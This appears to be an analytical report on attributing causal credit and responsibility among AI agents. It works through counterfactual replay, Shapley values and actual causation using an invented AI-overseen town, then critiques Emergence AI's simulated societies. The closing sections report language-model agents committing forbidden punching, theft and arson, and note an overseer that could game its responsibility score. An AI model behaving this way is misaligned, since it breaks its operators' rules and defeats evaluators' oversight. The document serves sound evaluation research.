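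Effects that pass through other agents are common in this simulator. *Agent-Specific Effects* examined 9,197 alternative actions in failed treatments, each of which would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. The effect through the clinician shrank as the clinician's trust in the AI increased, and was zero when the clinician never overrode the AI. But even at a fairly high trust setting of 0.6, nearly 40% of the AI's alternative actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician alone. An auditor who attributed the whole effect of those actions to the AI's medical judgment would often have been wrong.

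### A language model that gives instructions

The second experiment gave a language model a role closer to an overseer's. In a small grid world, a planner running on a Llama model instructed two actors, neural networks trained to carry out simple instructions. Each actor picked up an object and delivered it, earning 180 points for a pink object and 150 for a green one. On the way, the actors crossed colored cells and received a random penalty, which was much smaller if the object matched the cell's color. A separate program reported to the planner what the boxes contained and what each actor had picked up.

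In the recorded run, the planner sent both actors for pink objects, and together they scored 183.2 points. Triantafyllou and colleagues then forced the second actor to disobey and take a green object. In response, the planner sent that actor to the green delivery point, which it reached through green cells. In one sampled history, the pair scored 199.0, a total effect of +15.8.

That history lists every penalty, so we can calculate the two mixed versions by exchanging small penalties for large ones. The figures below describe this one history. The paper's estimates average over 100 draws of the noise and count later rewards slightly less.

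| | Agents move as they did | Agents move as they would after the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Penalties as if carrying pink** | 183.2 | 64.0 |
| **Penalties as if carrying green** | 3.2 | 199.0 |

The agent-specific effect is 64.0 − 183.2 = −119.2, and the state-specific effect is 3.2 − 183.2 = −180.0. They add up to −299.2, although the full change improved the score. Taking the green object helps only if the actor also takes the green route, and each mixed version sends the actor through cells of the wrong color. The reverse state-specific effect is 64.0 − 199.0 = −135.0. The theorem subtracts this from the agent-specific effect, which gives the correct total of −119.2 + 135.0 = 15.8.

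By this calculation, the change hurt through the agents and helped through the world. Calculating the routes in the other order reverses the signs, giving a harm of 180.0 through the world and a benefit of 195.8 through the agents. When the routes interact this strongly, the sign of each part depends on the order, so an evaluator should not tell a town council that the overseer "helped through one route and harmed through the other" based on a single decomposition.

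Triantafyllou and colleagues repeated the experiment but changed the planner's instruction instead. They made the planner tell the second actor to fetch the green object, and the actor obeyed. The total effect was the same as before, but now all of it passed through the second actor's choices, and both state-specific effects were zero, because the planner can give instructions but cannot move anything in the grid.

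An overseer that only sets rules is in the same position. If households in the reservoir town decide how closely to follow their quotas, any harm from a quota passes through their choices, even though it starts with the overseer. If the program instead shuts each tap once a household reaches its quota, the same quota acts directly on the world. The result therefore depends partly on where the programmer draws the line between agents and environment.

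The method can also give an overseer a score of zero when its reaction mattered. When the second actor disobeyed, the planner changed its next instruction. Yet Triantafyllou and colleagues found that the planner's share was zero and the second actor's was the whole when they divided the agent part by Shapley values, which average each agent's added effect over all orders of joining. The calculation sets the actor's moves directly, so the planner's instruction cannot change them. In a town where households obey, the overseer's later quotas could receive a zero for the same reason.

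### Different mechanisms behind the same behavior

All these effects are defined by comparing versions of a run with the same noise, so the data may not determine them, because several causal models can fit the same data. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example with four possible outcomes.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
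|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual decision** | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| **Alternative decision** | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Suppose a program draws a number between 0 and 1 and gives each outcome a stretch of that range as long as its probability. Outcome 2 occurred, so the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. If the stretches are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the same number would have produced outcome 3 under the alternative. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it would have produced outcome 4. Under either decision, the two programs produce each outcome at the same rate, so no amount of testing from outside could distinguish them.

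Triantafyllou and colleagues deal with this by assuming *noise monotonicity*. Each variable's possible values are ordered, and for any fixed values of its causes, a higher draw of the noise never leads to a lower value. This is plausible for the water level, since more rain should never leave less water. Once the evaluator has chosen the orders, each counterfactual has a single answer. But a model with this property can reproduce the behavior of any such system, so the data can never show that the assumption is false.

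The grid world satisfies the assumption by design. In the recorded run, the second actor lost 25 points, the largest of the three small penalties, at each of four pink cells. With the same draws, it would have lost 70 points, the largest of the three large penalties, at each cell with a green object, which is where the 3.2 in the table comes from.

The researchers knew the sepsis simulator's probabilities but not its mechanism, so they had to choose the orders themselves. Five other sets of orders, picked at random, gave similar average results. This supports the averages, but it gives much less support to the division of 0.82 for one patient. In another test, *Agent-Specific Effects* used a simulated graph with a known mechanism, in which six agents tried to spread themselves evenly. Assuming a wrong order there could cause large errors, although exactly reversing the right order caused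 fairly small ones.

### Keeping a language model's noise

The words a language model might choose have no natural order, so an evaluator needs another assumption for them. Oberst and Sontag propose *counterfactual stability*. If outcome i occurred, the alternative can change it to outcome j only if j became more likely relative to i. In symbols, with p for the actual probabilities and p′ for the alternative ones, a change from i to j requires

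p′ⱼ/pⱼ > p′ᵢ/pᵢ.

In the example with four outcomes, this rules out a change from outcome 2 to outcome 3, because outcome 3 became less likely while outcome 2 did not. It still allows a change from outcome 2 to outcome 4.

The *Gumbel-max* method is one mechanism with this property. For each option j, the program draws a uniform random number uⱼ and calculates gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ), which follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution. It then picks the option with the largest value of

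log pⱼ + gⱼ.

This selects each option with exactly its probability under p. The noise g does not depend on the probabilities, so when a decision changes p to p′, the evaluator can keep the same g and see which option is now selected.

The chance that outcome i occurs under both decisions is 1 divided by the sum, over all outcomes j, of the larger of pⱼ/pᵢ and p′ⱼ/p′ᵢ. For outcome 2 this is 1/5.2, or about 0.19. Outcome 2 had a probability of 0.25. Given that it occurred, there is a 77% chance that it would also have occurred under the other decision, and a 23% chance that outcome 4 would have replaced it. The two programs that use stretches of a line fit the same data as this mechanism, but one gave outcome 3 for certain and the other gave outcome 4 for certain.

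*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) applies Gumbel-max to each token a language model writes. As with paired runs, reusing the seed alone could misalign the random numbers, so the program stores the state of the random number generator for each token. It then changes one word and generates the rest with the original noise.

In their example, a model wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a magical island and loses everything. The researchers then changed her name to Maeve. With new noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the original noise, the captain again sailed in search of an island that grants a wish, but she wished for her lost love and got him back. A household in the reservoir town could react just as unexpectedly to a trivial change in the wording of a notice, but by reusing the original noise, the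 evaluator could rule out new noise as the reason.

Across 4,000 edited answers from each of two models, text generated with the original noise was closer to the first version than text generated with new noise. This was true even when the program considered only the most likely tokens, a common setting that removes the guarantee of counterfactual stability.

If nobody saved the noise, an investigator can still infer part of it. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) draw noise values that would have produced the recorded text, then run an altered model with them. They found that edits meant to change one thing, such as how a model handles gender, also changed unrelated sentences. This method requires the model's probabilities for every token, so a transcript alone is not enough. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise to rewrite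 student essays toward a different score, with a setting that controls how strongly the noise keeps the new essay close to the original.

Using Gumbel noise remains a convention. Ravfogel and colleagues defend it mainly on the grounds that psychologists and economists have long used similar models of choice. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, show that other mechanisms also satisfy counterfactual stability, and that stability can allow results it seems designed to exclude. In their example, the probabilities of a "bad", "better" or "best" outcome are 20%, 30% and 50% without a treatment and 20%, 20% and 60% with it. An untreated patient had the "better" outcome. Doctors may know that the treatment never makes anyone worse, yet stability allows that this patient would have had a "bad" outcome with treatment, because treatment lowers the probability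 of "better" but not of "bad".

The more cautious approach is to calculate the range of answers across all compatible mechanisms. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives formulas for these ranges at each step of a run. In one small example, the probability of a counterfactual outcome was 0.65 under Gumbel-max, but could be anything from 0 to 1 across the compatible mechanisms. The ranges are often narrower, with an average width per step of 0.14 in a sepsis simulator and 0.65 in a grid world where actions often went wrong. Adding counterfactual stability and a further assumption narrowed these only to 0.138 and 0.55. Since the uncertainty can grow with each step, the range for a 52-week run could easily be too wide to support a verdict.

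### What full access to a simulator settles

Someone who controls the reservoir town's program can see how it turns noise into outcomes. They can read the code that generates the rain, and if they run the households' language model themselves, they can record its noise too. The question "Would this reservoir have survived with the sluice shut?" then has a definite answer for this program.

Full access also avoids errors from a badly estimated model of the world. Oberst and Sontag deliberately trained a treatment policy on sepsis records that left out patients' glucose levels and diabetes. About 10% of the 1,000 recorded patients had died but, according to the resulting model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In the case they examined closely, the new policy stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and the model predicted a quick discharge because it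 had no information about glucose. In the full simulator, the new policy did worse than the old one.

The answer still depends on the sampler, which the programmer may have chosen without thinking about it. Replacing a Gumbel-max sampler with one that uses stretches of a line would not change any household's probabilities, so the risk of a dry reservoir would stay the same under every policy. But it could change which of the dry reservoirs would not have run dry with the sluice shut. An evaluator who wants to make a claim about the households rather than the sampling code should repeat the analysis with several samplers. If the samplers give different answers for a particular run, the evidence supports a claim about risk but not about that run.

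Access to the code also doesn't make every mixed version of a run meaningful. To calculate Y₀₁ for a strict quota, the program has to make households act as they would under that quota while the generous one remains in force. Some households would appeal against the strict quota, which doesn't exist in the mixed version. The programmer has to decide what such an appeal does, and part of the measured effect will come from that decision.

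## Dividing responsibility among several agents

In the invented reservoir town, fifty households respond to the overseer's quotas. If both the quotas and the households helped to empty the reservoir, people will ask how much responsibility the overseer and each household bear for the harm. AI researchers face a similar problem when they train a team of agents that receives one shared score. The training program has to work out which agents' actions to encourage, a task called *credit assignment*.

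### How training methods give credit

The simplest method rewards every agent with the team's score, but then the effects of everyone else's actions drown out the effect of its own. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed *difference rewards* to deal with this. In the notation of Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, the difference reward for agent a is

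Dᵃ = r(s, u) − r(s, (u⁻ᵃ, cᵃ)).

Here r is the team's reward, s the state, u everyone's actions, u⁻ᵃ the actions of everyone except a, and cᵃ a default action for a. Agent a cannot change the second term, so any action that raises its difference reward also raises the team's reward. One version removes the agent's effects altogether, which *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* compares to a world in which the agent "had never existed".

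Someone has to choose the default action, and Foerster and colleagues point out that this can be difficult. Their method, COMA, compares the agent's action with the average over its own policy:

Aᵃ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵃ(u′ | τᵃ) Q(s, (u⁻ᵃ, u′)).

Q is the expected future reward, which a neural network called a critic learns to estimate. The sum runs over every action u′ open to agent a, with each term weighted by the probability πᵃ that a would choose that action after observing the history τᵃ. In battles in the video game StarCraft, COMA performed significantly better on average than other multi-agent methods of the same type.

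Suppose the overseer sets a single quota for the year. The reservoir runs dry with probability 0.7 under a generous quota and 0.3 under a strict one. With the strict quota as the default, the generous quota adds 0.4 to the risk. COMA instead compares the generous quota with the average risk across the overseer's possible choices, weighted by how often it makes each one. If the overseer chooses the generous quota nine times in ten, that average is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, so the generous quota adds only 0.04. As with redrawing a decision, the figure would be zero if the overseer always chose the generous quota.

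Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, try to separate skill from luck. In their example, Alice plays soccer badly with children she has never met, but her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent and they win. Ordinary training would reinforce Alice's mistakes. Mesnard and colleagues instead measure her result against

Gₜ − V(Xₜ, Φₜ),

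where Gₜ is the reward from time t onward, Xₜ is what the agent knew, Φₜ is information learned afterward, and V is the expected reward given both. Once we know how good Megan is, a win was nearly certain, so Alice gets almost no credit for it.

For this to work, Φₜ must be independent of the agent's action, given what the agent knew. In the reservoir town, Φₜ could include the year's rain, which no quota can change. It could not include hoarding, because the quotas may have caused it, and the calculation would then count any damage the overseer caused this way as bad luck. When Mesnard and colleagues weakened the independence requirement in a simple test, the agent learned far less because it attributed the effects of its own actions to chance.

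### Why good training signals do not settle a single case

A training method needs only the right average adjustment over many episodes, and errors about individual episodes can cancel, so Q and V average over possible futures. Mesnard and colleagues note that Q is for answering "What would happen if" and not "What would have happened if". They also treat an agent's later actions as chance when crediting an earlier one, but an evaluator of the overseer would count all 52 quotas as the overseer's own.

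In training, COMA's baseline makes learning less noisy without changing the average adjustment, so a trainer can choose whichever baseline works best, but in an evaluation the baseline determines how much credit each action gets. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, demonstrate both points. They divide the outcome of one recorded run among an agent's actions, and prove that training gets the same average adjustment whatever baseline policy they use. But the credit for particular actions depended on the baseline in a small puzzle, where an agent collects a key, opens a door and reaches a goal in 13 steps. Compared with a random agent, nearly every step earned similar credit. Compared with an agent that heads for the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door earned almost none, because the baseline agent would have taken them anyway.

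Their method is closer to what an evaluator needs, since it starts from a particular run and reuses its noise. However, it reuses the noise only while the replay is in the same state as the original. In the reservoir town, if the water level in week 2 were slightly different, the replay would draw new random events from then on. We therefore could not use the method to find out whether the reservoir would have survived the weather that actually followed.

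### Credit in teams of language models

In a team of language models, an action is often a whole message. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, value a message by counterfactual replay, replacing it with another message the same agent might have written and continuing the run from there. They tested this on a pair of agents, one that plans a solution and one that writes it. With four continuations per message, their ranking of the alternatives had a correlation of 0.69 with a separate ranking based on 16 continuations. There was little room to do better, since two separate 16-continuation rankings had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other. A critic trained on the same runs to predict a message's value reached only 0.29, so for this team at least, replay ranked messages much better than prediction did.

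Chen and colleagues also show that deleting an agent measures the value of having it there, not the value of what it wrote, because deletion changes what every later agent reads. More runs do not remove this discrepancy. Their replays, like any others, depend on a complete saved record. Their teams also made only two to ten decisions per run, far fewer than a simulated town would make in a year.

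The usual objection to rerunning altered systems is the computation required. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the method as computationally demanding and unstable in large workflows. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) looks for baselines that need less computation but still discourage free-riding, in which an agent shares the reward without contributing. Such baselines are a reasonable compromise for training, where a rough signal may be enough. Liu and Li's survey of the field, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), ranks the evidence by causal strength. Scores for apparent progress are weakest, tracing which information entered later decisions is stronger, and counterfactual replay is strongest.

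### Dividing a joint effect

Suppose the evaluator of the reservoir town uses the fixed rule as the overseer's reference and never hoarding water as the households' reference. Running all four combinations gives these risks of a dry reservoir.

| | Households follow the reference | Households behave as they did |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer follows the reference** | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Overseer behaves as it did** | 0.2 | 0.7 |

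If the evaluator starts from what actually happened and replaces only the overseer, the risk falls from 0.7 to 0.3, an effect of 0.4. Replacing only the households lowers it to 0.2, an effect of 0.5. These effects are difference rewards with the sign reversed. They add up to 0.9, although replacing both parties lowers the risk by only 0.6. The extra 0.3 is risk that exists only when both parties behave as they did, so either replacement removes it and it is counted twice. If the evaluator starts from the reference town instead, the overseer's behavior alone adds 0.1 and the households' alone adds 0.2, which leaves out the 0.3 they produce together.

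The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages each party's added effect over every order in which the parties could join. Let v(S) be the risk when the parties in group S behave as they did and the rest follow the reference. With n parties, party i's value is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that excludes i. The town has only two orders. If the overseer joins first, it adds 0.1 and the households then add 0.5. If the households join first, they add 0.2 and the overseer adds 0.4. The averages are 0.25 for the overseer and 0.35 for the households, which add up to 0.6.

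Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, a party that never changes anything gets nothing, parties with identical effects get equal shares, and when two problems are combined, each party's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

In the town, this result amounts to splitting the joint 0.3 in half. Nothing about the reservoir makes an equal split correct, just as nothing does for Lewontin's mortar mixer and bricklayer. The overseer's 0.25 also doesn't predict the effect of any reform. Replacing the overseer lowers the risk by 0.4 if the households keep hoarding and by 0.1 if they have stopped. The town council should look at the four risks instead of this split.

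The evaluator also has to decide who counts as a party. Suppose the joint 0.3 arises only if all fifty households hoard. If each household counts separately, the overseer gets 1/51 of the joint part instead of half, and its Shapley value falls from 0.25 to about 0.11. Counting the households separately also raises the number of combinations to 2⁵¹, or about two quadrillion, so in practice researchers estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orderings of the parties.

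### Two tests of Shapley attribution

Shah tested this kind of sampling on the artificial model in which two steps both had to go wrong. The program gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45, close to the 0.455 that each should get by symmetry, and gave an irrelevant third step approximately zero. The total was 0.909, and the true value was 0.91. This shows that the program calculates Shapley values correctly in a tiny example, but not that an equal split correctly describes responsibility.

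*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) applies Shapley values to teams of agents. The method fits a causal model to recorded games, replaces agents' actions with random ones, and estimates how the outcome would have changed. It also calculates a "synergy index" meant to show whether the team achieves more than its members would separately. The experiments covered 90 episodes in four small environments with two or three agents each.

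| Environment | Value for each agent |
|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 4.87, 5.33 |
| Cooperative navigation | −6.60, −9.41, −10.46 |
| Predators and prey | −8.33, 3.33 |
| Traffic lights | −1.08, −0.54, −0.71 |

Seven of the ten agents had negative values, which means that random actions would have done better. Elsewhere, the paper contradicts the table by saying that all three cooperative navigation agents improved the outcome by these amounts and that every agent in the traffic task contributed positively.

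Weinberg sampled 15 or 12 groups to approximate values that a direct calculation would have given exactly, since two or three agents form only four or eight possible groups. The synergy index divides by the team's outcome or the sum of the individual outcomes, whichever is larger, which reverses the index's sign when both are negative. The paper reports the index of +0.461 for cooperative navigation as the strongest case of positive synergy, but by the printed formula it would mean that the team did worse than the sum of its members. The claimed speed advantage over rival methods relies on estimates of the rival methods' running times.

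Weinberg acknowledges that the agents were poorly trained and that the results depend on the accuracy of the fitted model. In the grid task, the more skilled agent received the larger value, but none of the environments had a known correct division. We would not rely on MACIE's attributions without a test like Shah's.

### Two sufficient causes, a backup and an omission

Some cases are difficult even when the evaluator knows every outcome exactly. In the earlier reservoir example, there were 15 units of water to spare, and the overseer's release and the households' hoarding each took 10, so both were necessary to empty it. If there were only 8 units to spare, either one would have emptied it alone, which philosophers call *overdetermination*. Replacing just one party would then change nothing, so each gets an effect of zero for a disaster they produced together. Shapley values give each of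 them half, which seems more sensible.

The next case involves preemption. The overseer raises the quota and the reservoir runs dry. If the overseer had refused, the households would have voted to raise the quota themselves, with the same result. If the households' reference is to accept whatever quota they get, the four outcomes are the same as in the overdetermined case. The households therefore get half of the harm again, although they never voted, because a Shapley value depends only on the outcome of each combination, not on whether a party acted or was only ready to act.

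In the last case, the overseer could have prevented the harm but did nothing. An overseer that never sets a quota leaves the town with the same 0.6 risk it would face without an overseer. If the default action is to do nothing, the overseer's difference reward is zero by definition, however easily it could have saved the reservoir. Compared with the fixed rule, its inaction adds 0.3 to the risk, so whether an omission counts depends on the reference policy.

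### Actual causes

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of causes in single cases that deals with preemption. In a standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Nearly everyone says that Suzy broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later if she hadn't thrown hers.

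The latest version, in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015), defines X = x as an *actual cause* of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions.

1. X = x and φ both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables W such that, if W keeps the values w it actually had and X changes to some x′, then φ does not happen. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

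Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is a cause. If we remove Billy's throw instead, the bottle still breaks no matter which facts we hold fixed, so his throw is not a cause.

The same reasoning applies to the households' vote. The households did not raise the quota, and if the evaluator holds that fixed but supposes that the overseer refused, the reservoir survives. The overseer's decision, not the households' readiness to vote, is therefore an actual cause. In the overdetermined case, the release and the hoarding are jointly the cause, and each is what Halpern calls part of a cause.

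An omission can also be an actual cause, because "did not cut the quota" is a value of a variable like any other. But a neighboring town's failure to send water would also qualify if the model included it. Halpern writes that considering what is normal can resolve many of the problem cases. Applying this to the reservoir again requires asking what the overseer was supposed to do.

The definition's history is a reason for caution. Halpern and Pearl published the original in 2001 and revised it in 2005 after a counterexample. Others then found counterexamples to the revision. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) objects that one condition in the original, meant to ensure that the cause was sufficient for the outcome, does not express causal sufficiency. The 2015 version no longer needs that condition. Halpern says no one can convincingly prove that a definition is the right one,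 only show that it is useful.

The definition is hard to apply even with a complete causal model of the run, because the number of sets W to check grows very quickly with the number of variables. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) therefore uses approximate searches. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) does something similar for teams of agents that make decisions in sequence.

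### Degrees of responsibility

An actual cause either exists or does not, but responsibility seems to come in degrees. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the *degree of responsibility* of a cause as

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each winning vote was decisive, so k is 0 and each winning voter's degree is 1. In an 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before one vote mattered, so the degree is 1/6.

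Suppose all 50 households hoard water, and the reservoir runs dry if at least 20 do. For one household to be decisive, 30 others would have to stop, so each household's degree of responsibility is 1/31. If a strict quota would have stopped all the hoarding, the overseer's generous quota was decisive and its degree is 1. These degrees add up to about 2.6, so they are not shares of a whole, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that they do not behave like probabilities. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, says that they match, at least qualitatively, how people assign responsibility.

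The degree can also depend on details of the model, even when the facts are the same. One example involves the households that would have raised the quota themselves. If the evaluator may consider a town where these households wanted to vote but somehow did not, no other change is necessary and the overseer's degree is 1. If that scenario seems too artificial, the evaluator must also change the households' willingness to vote, and the degree falls to 1/2.

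Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from *blame*. Someone's degree of blame is their expected degree of responsibility, given what they knew or should have known. In one of their examples, only one member of a ten-person firing squad has live bullets, and nobody knows who. That person has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10. Now suppose the overseer sets a quota that will empty the reservoir only if the spring rains fail, which has a forecast probability of 10%. If the rains fail, the overseer's degree of responsibility is 1 and its degree of blame is 0.1. Chockler and Halpern add that neither number settles moral questions, because neither depends on the person's intentions or the alternatives available.

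### Baselines and unequal authority

One of critics' two main complaints about using Shapley values to divide responsibility is that the values depend on the chosen baseline. Suppose the evaluator changes the baseline to a town with no overseer, where the risk is 0.6 if the households hoard and 0.2 if they do not. The overseer's Shapley value falls from 0.25 to 0.05, and the households' rises from 0.35 to 0.45, although no one's behavior has changed.

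Every causal comparison needs a baseline, so this is no special defect of Shapley values, but an evaluator who reports only "the overseer was responsible for 0.25" hides the choice of baseline. A better axiomatic formula won't remove that choice. In *It Pays to Brag?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) study credit for work that its creator could have produced in several ways. They prove that under Shapley's conditions, credit depends only on how the creator actually produced the work. Alternatives can still matter if the evaluator builds them into the values v(S) from the start. A better policy that an overseer could have followed therefore affects its Shapley value only if the evaluator chose that policy as the reference.

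The symmetry condition requires equal shares only for parties with identical effects. The other complaint, that the formula treats an overseer and a household as equals even though the overseer makes the rules the household lives under, is therefore only partly right. The overseer's power affects the outcomes, and the formula includes that effect in its share. In the town where 20 hoarding households are enough to empty the reservoir and a strict quota would have stopped them all, the overseer's Shapley value is 31/51, or about 0.61, and each household's is about 0.008.

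Authority does not affect how the formula divides a joint effect between two parties. The overseer and the households split the joint 0.3 equally, even though the overseer set the quotas and the households reacted to them. Doron-Arad and Mossel mention several variants that allow for precedence or causal order. If the evaluator counts only the order in which the overseer acts first, the overseer's share is 0.1 and the households' is 0.5. This is odd if authority increases responsibility, because the overseer made the rules but gets the smallest share it could have. Counting only the other order gives the overseer 0.4. The evaluator still has to decide how authority should affect responsibility, and can then choose a variant that reflects that view.

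We think 0.4 is the most useful of these figures for judging an overseer. The overseer had to govern households that tended to hoard, and 0.4 is the risk it added with those households compared with the fixed rule. Someone evaluating the households could likewise hold the overseer's behavior fixed and report 0.5. The two figures do not need to add up to 0.6, because they describe different reforms.

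*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) already uses Shapley-based rewards to train teams of language models, but Doron-Arad and Mossel show that fair credit can reward bad choices. In a version of their example, someone can make either something worth 0.01 alone or something worth 1 whose value comes entirely from another person's work. Fair credit gives them 0.01 for the first and nothing for the second. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, argue more generally that a measure of responsibility should account for an agent's ability to manipulate its own score. An overseer penalized only for its own share of the harm could improve its score by letting the households set the quotas, even if the reservoir then ran dry more often.

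## What published simulations of AI-run societies show

Emergence World is a simulated town in which language-model agents live for weeks. In 2026, Emergence AI ran five copies of it for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four of the copies each used a different language model for all ten agents. The fifth used a mixture of those four models.

Each agent has a job, such as risk researcher or conflict mediator, and more than 120 tools for activities like talking, trading and voting. Some tools let agents punch, steal and commit arson, although the rules forbid all three. Agents lose energy constantly and die if it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, which agents earn by presenting their achievements to one another for a grant. Any agent can propose a law at the town hall, and a proposal passes with 70% approval. All five towns started with the same jobs, rules and resources.

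The crime totals below come from Emergence AI's website, and the other figures come from its paper.

| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Voting | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favor | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | Moderate, 55% to 85% in favor | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | A few proposals | 0 |
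| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | No votes | 0 |
| Mixture | 352 | 3 | Most active, about 55% in favor | 15 |

The crime totals can mislead because the towns lasted for different lengths of time. The Grok town had 183 crimes in about four days and the Gemini town had 683 in 15 days, so both averaged about 46 a day.

The table also doesn't show that crime caused the deaths in the Grok town. Agents die only if they run out of energy or the others vote to remove them, so crime could kill them only indirectly, for example if thefts left victims unable to recharge. The Gemini town had the most crimes but no deaths, while everyone in the GPT-5-mini town died within a week after only two crimes. The paper does not trace the causes of the Grok agents' deaths.

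### Who was in charge

Emergence World has no overseer, because the agents described in the paper "govern themselves" by voting, and the separate program that carries out their laws takes no initiative of its own. Journalists nevertheless described the experiment as a test of AI rulers. Angelo's Fortune article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (2026), described the simulations as "each governed by a different AI". Gizmodo described the models as "in charge" of a society, and Riethmüller, in *Research simulation*, wrote that the researchers gave each model control of a city of ten agents.

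In this experiment, all ten residents changed model together, so the results describe populations. The collapse would be a reason to try another overseer if Grok had been overseeing a fixed population. To learn how well each model governs, researchers could create a single office with real powers and have each of the four models govern each of the four populations.

One passage in the paper makes a causal claim that the study's design doesn't support, describing a high crime count under identical rules as "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions". According to the limitations section, however, readers should treat the observations as illustrations "rather than as causal claims about the underlying models", and the company's website has a similar disclaimer.

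The disclaimers are right. Because the towns had identical rules, the rules can't explain why their outcomes differed, but chance, feedback among ten copies of one model, or an interaction between the model and this particular town still could. The town's design also encourages some crimes. Agents have a need called influence, and their instructions list punching and intimidation among the ways to restore it, just before warning that physical violence is criminal. The conflict mediator's job description recommends physical confrontations. A model that responds to this encouragement might commit few crimes in a town without it. Emergence AI could measure the effect of those lines by deleting them and running the towns again.

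The instructions also include the name of the model each agent runs on, so changing the model changes the text the agents read. Leaving out the name would remove this difference.

The role of chance is harder to assess because Emergence AI reports only one "representative" run per town and does not give the number of runs. It ran each configuration several times and found that the overall pattern stayed the same while the numbers varied. If every Grok town collapsed and every Claude town survived, that would be good evidence that ten Grok agents do worse than ten Claude agents under these conditions, though with only three runs of each, the result would not be statistically significant. The researchers also assigned the labels for each town's pattern, such as "collapse", themselves.

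Even a well-replicated result would apply only to these models. The researchers chose cheaper versions to limit the cost of running ten agents for 15 days, and they warn that each company's best model might behave differently.

### Grok agents among other models

The mixed town offers some evidence that an agent's behavior depends on its neighbors. In the all-Grok town, 4.6% of actions were violations, while the three Grok agents in the mixed town committed ten violations in 2,277 actions, or 0.4%. The paper suggests that a "low-violation majority" restrained them, but in the same section it describes the two Claude agents in that town as exposed to a "high-violation majority". The first description is more accurate by head count, because two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's breakdown by agent, and the other eight agents committed 21.

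The difference between the Grok agents in the two towns has several other possible explanations. In the mixed town, they held only three of the ten jobs: agent scientist, capability architect and intelligence specialist. The trouble in the all-Grok town started when the intelligence specialist punched the conflict mediator, who hit back, and the resource strategist then robbed the mediator. In the mixed town, the mediator and the strategist ran on Gemini. A fairer comparison would use the same three jobs in both towns.

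The two rates also cover different periods, because the all-Grok town lasted only four days. In the mixed town, one agent, the intelligence specialist, committed nine of the ten violations. The 2,277 actions came from only three agents in one run, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent actions would be.

Jobs and individual histories probably affect violation rates more than the paper suggests. It argues that the rates follow the model and not the job, because the risk researcher's rate was 0.07% when it ran on Claude in the mixed town and 3.6% when it ran on Grok in the all-Grok town. But the risk researcher's neighbors also changed, so the difference may not be due to the model alone. Rates also varied among agents that shared both a model and a town, with the three Gemini agents in the mixed town at 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%.

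A better test would put one Grok agent among nine Claude agents, rotate it through the ten jobs, and repeat each arrangement with new random events. The results would then be compared with those from the same rotation using a tenth Claude agent in place of Grok.

The Claude agents changed in the opposite direction, from no violations in their own town to three in 8,168 actions in the mixed one. The paper calls this "normative drift", meaning that agents adopt the standards of those around them. Kade, one of the two Claude agents in the mixed town, committed all three violations in a single episode. Flora had burned down Kade's home and twice burned the library, and Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice.

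Kade may have retaliated without any change in standards. Nobody burned down a home in the all-Claude town, so that town cannot show how Claude agents respond to such an attack. Researchers could test this by running an all-Claude town with one added agent that has fixed instructions to commit arson. If the residents retaliated as Kade did, provocation would be enough to explain the episode.

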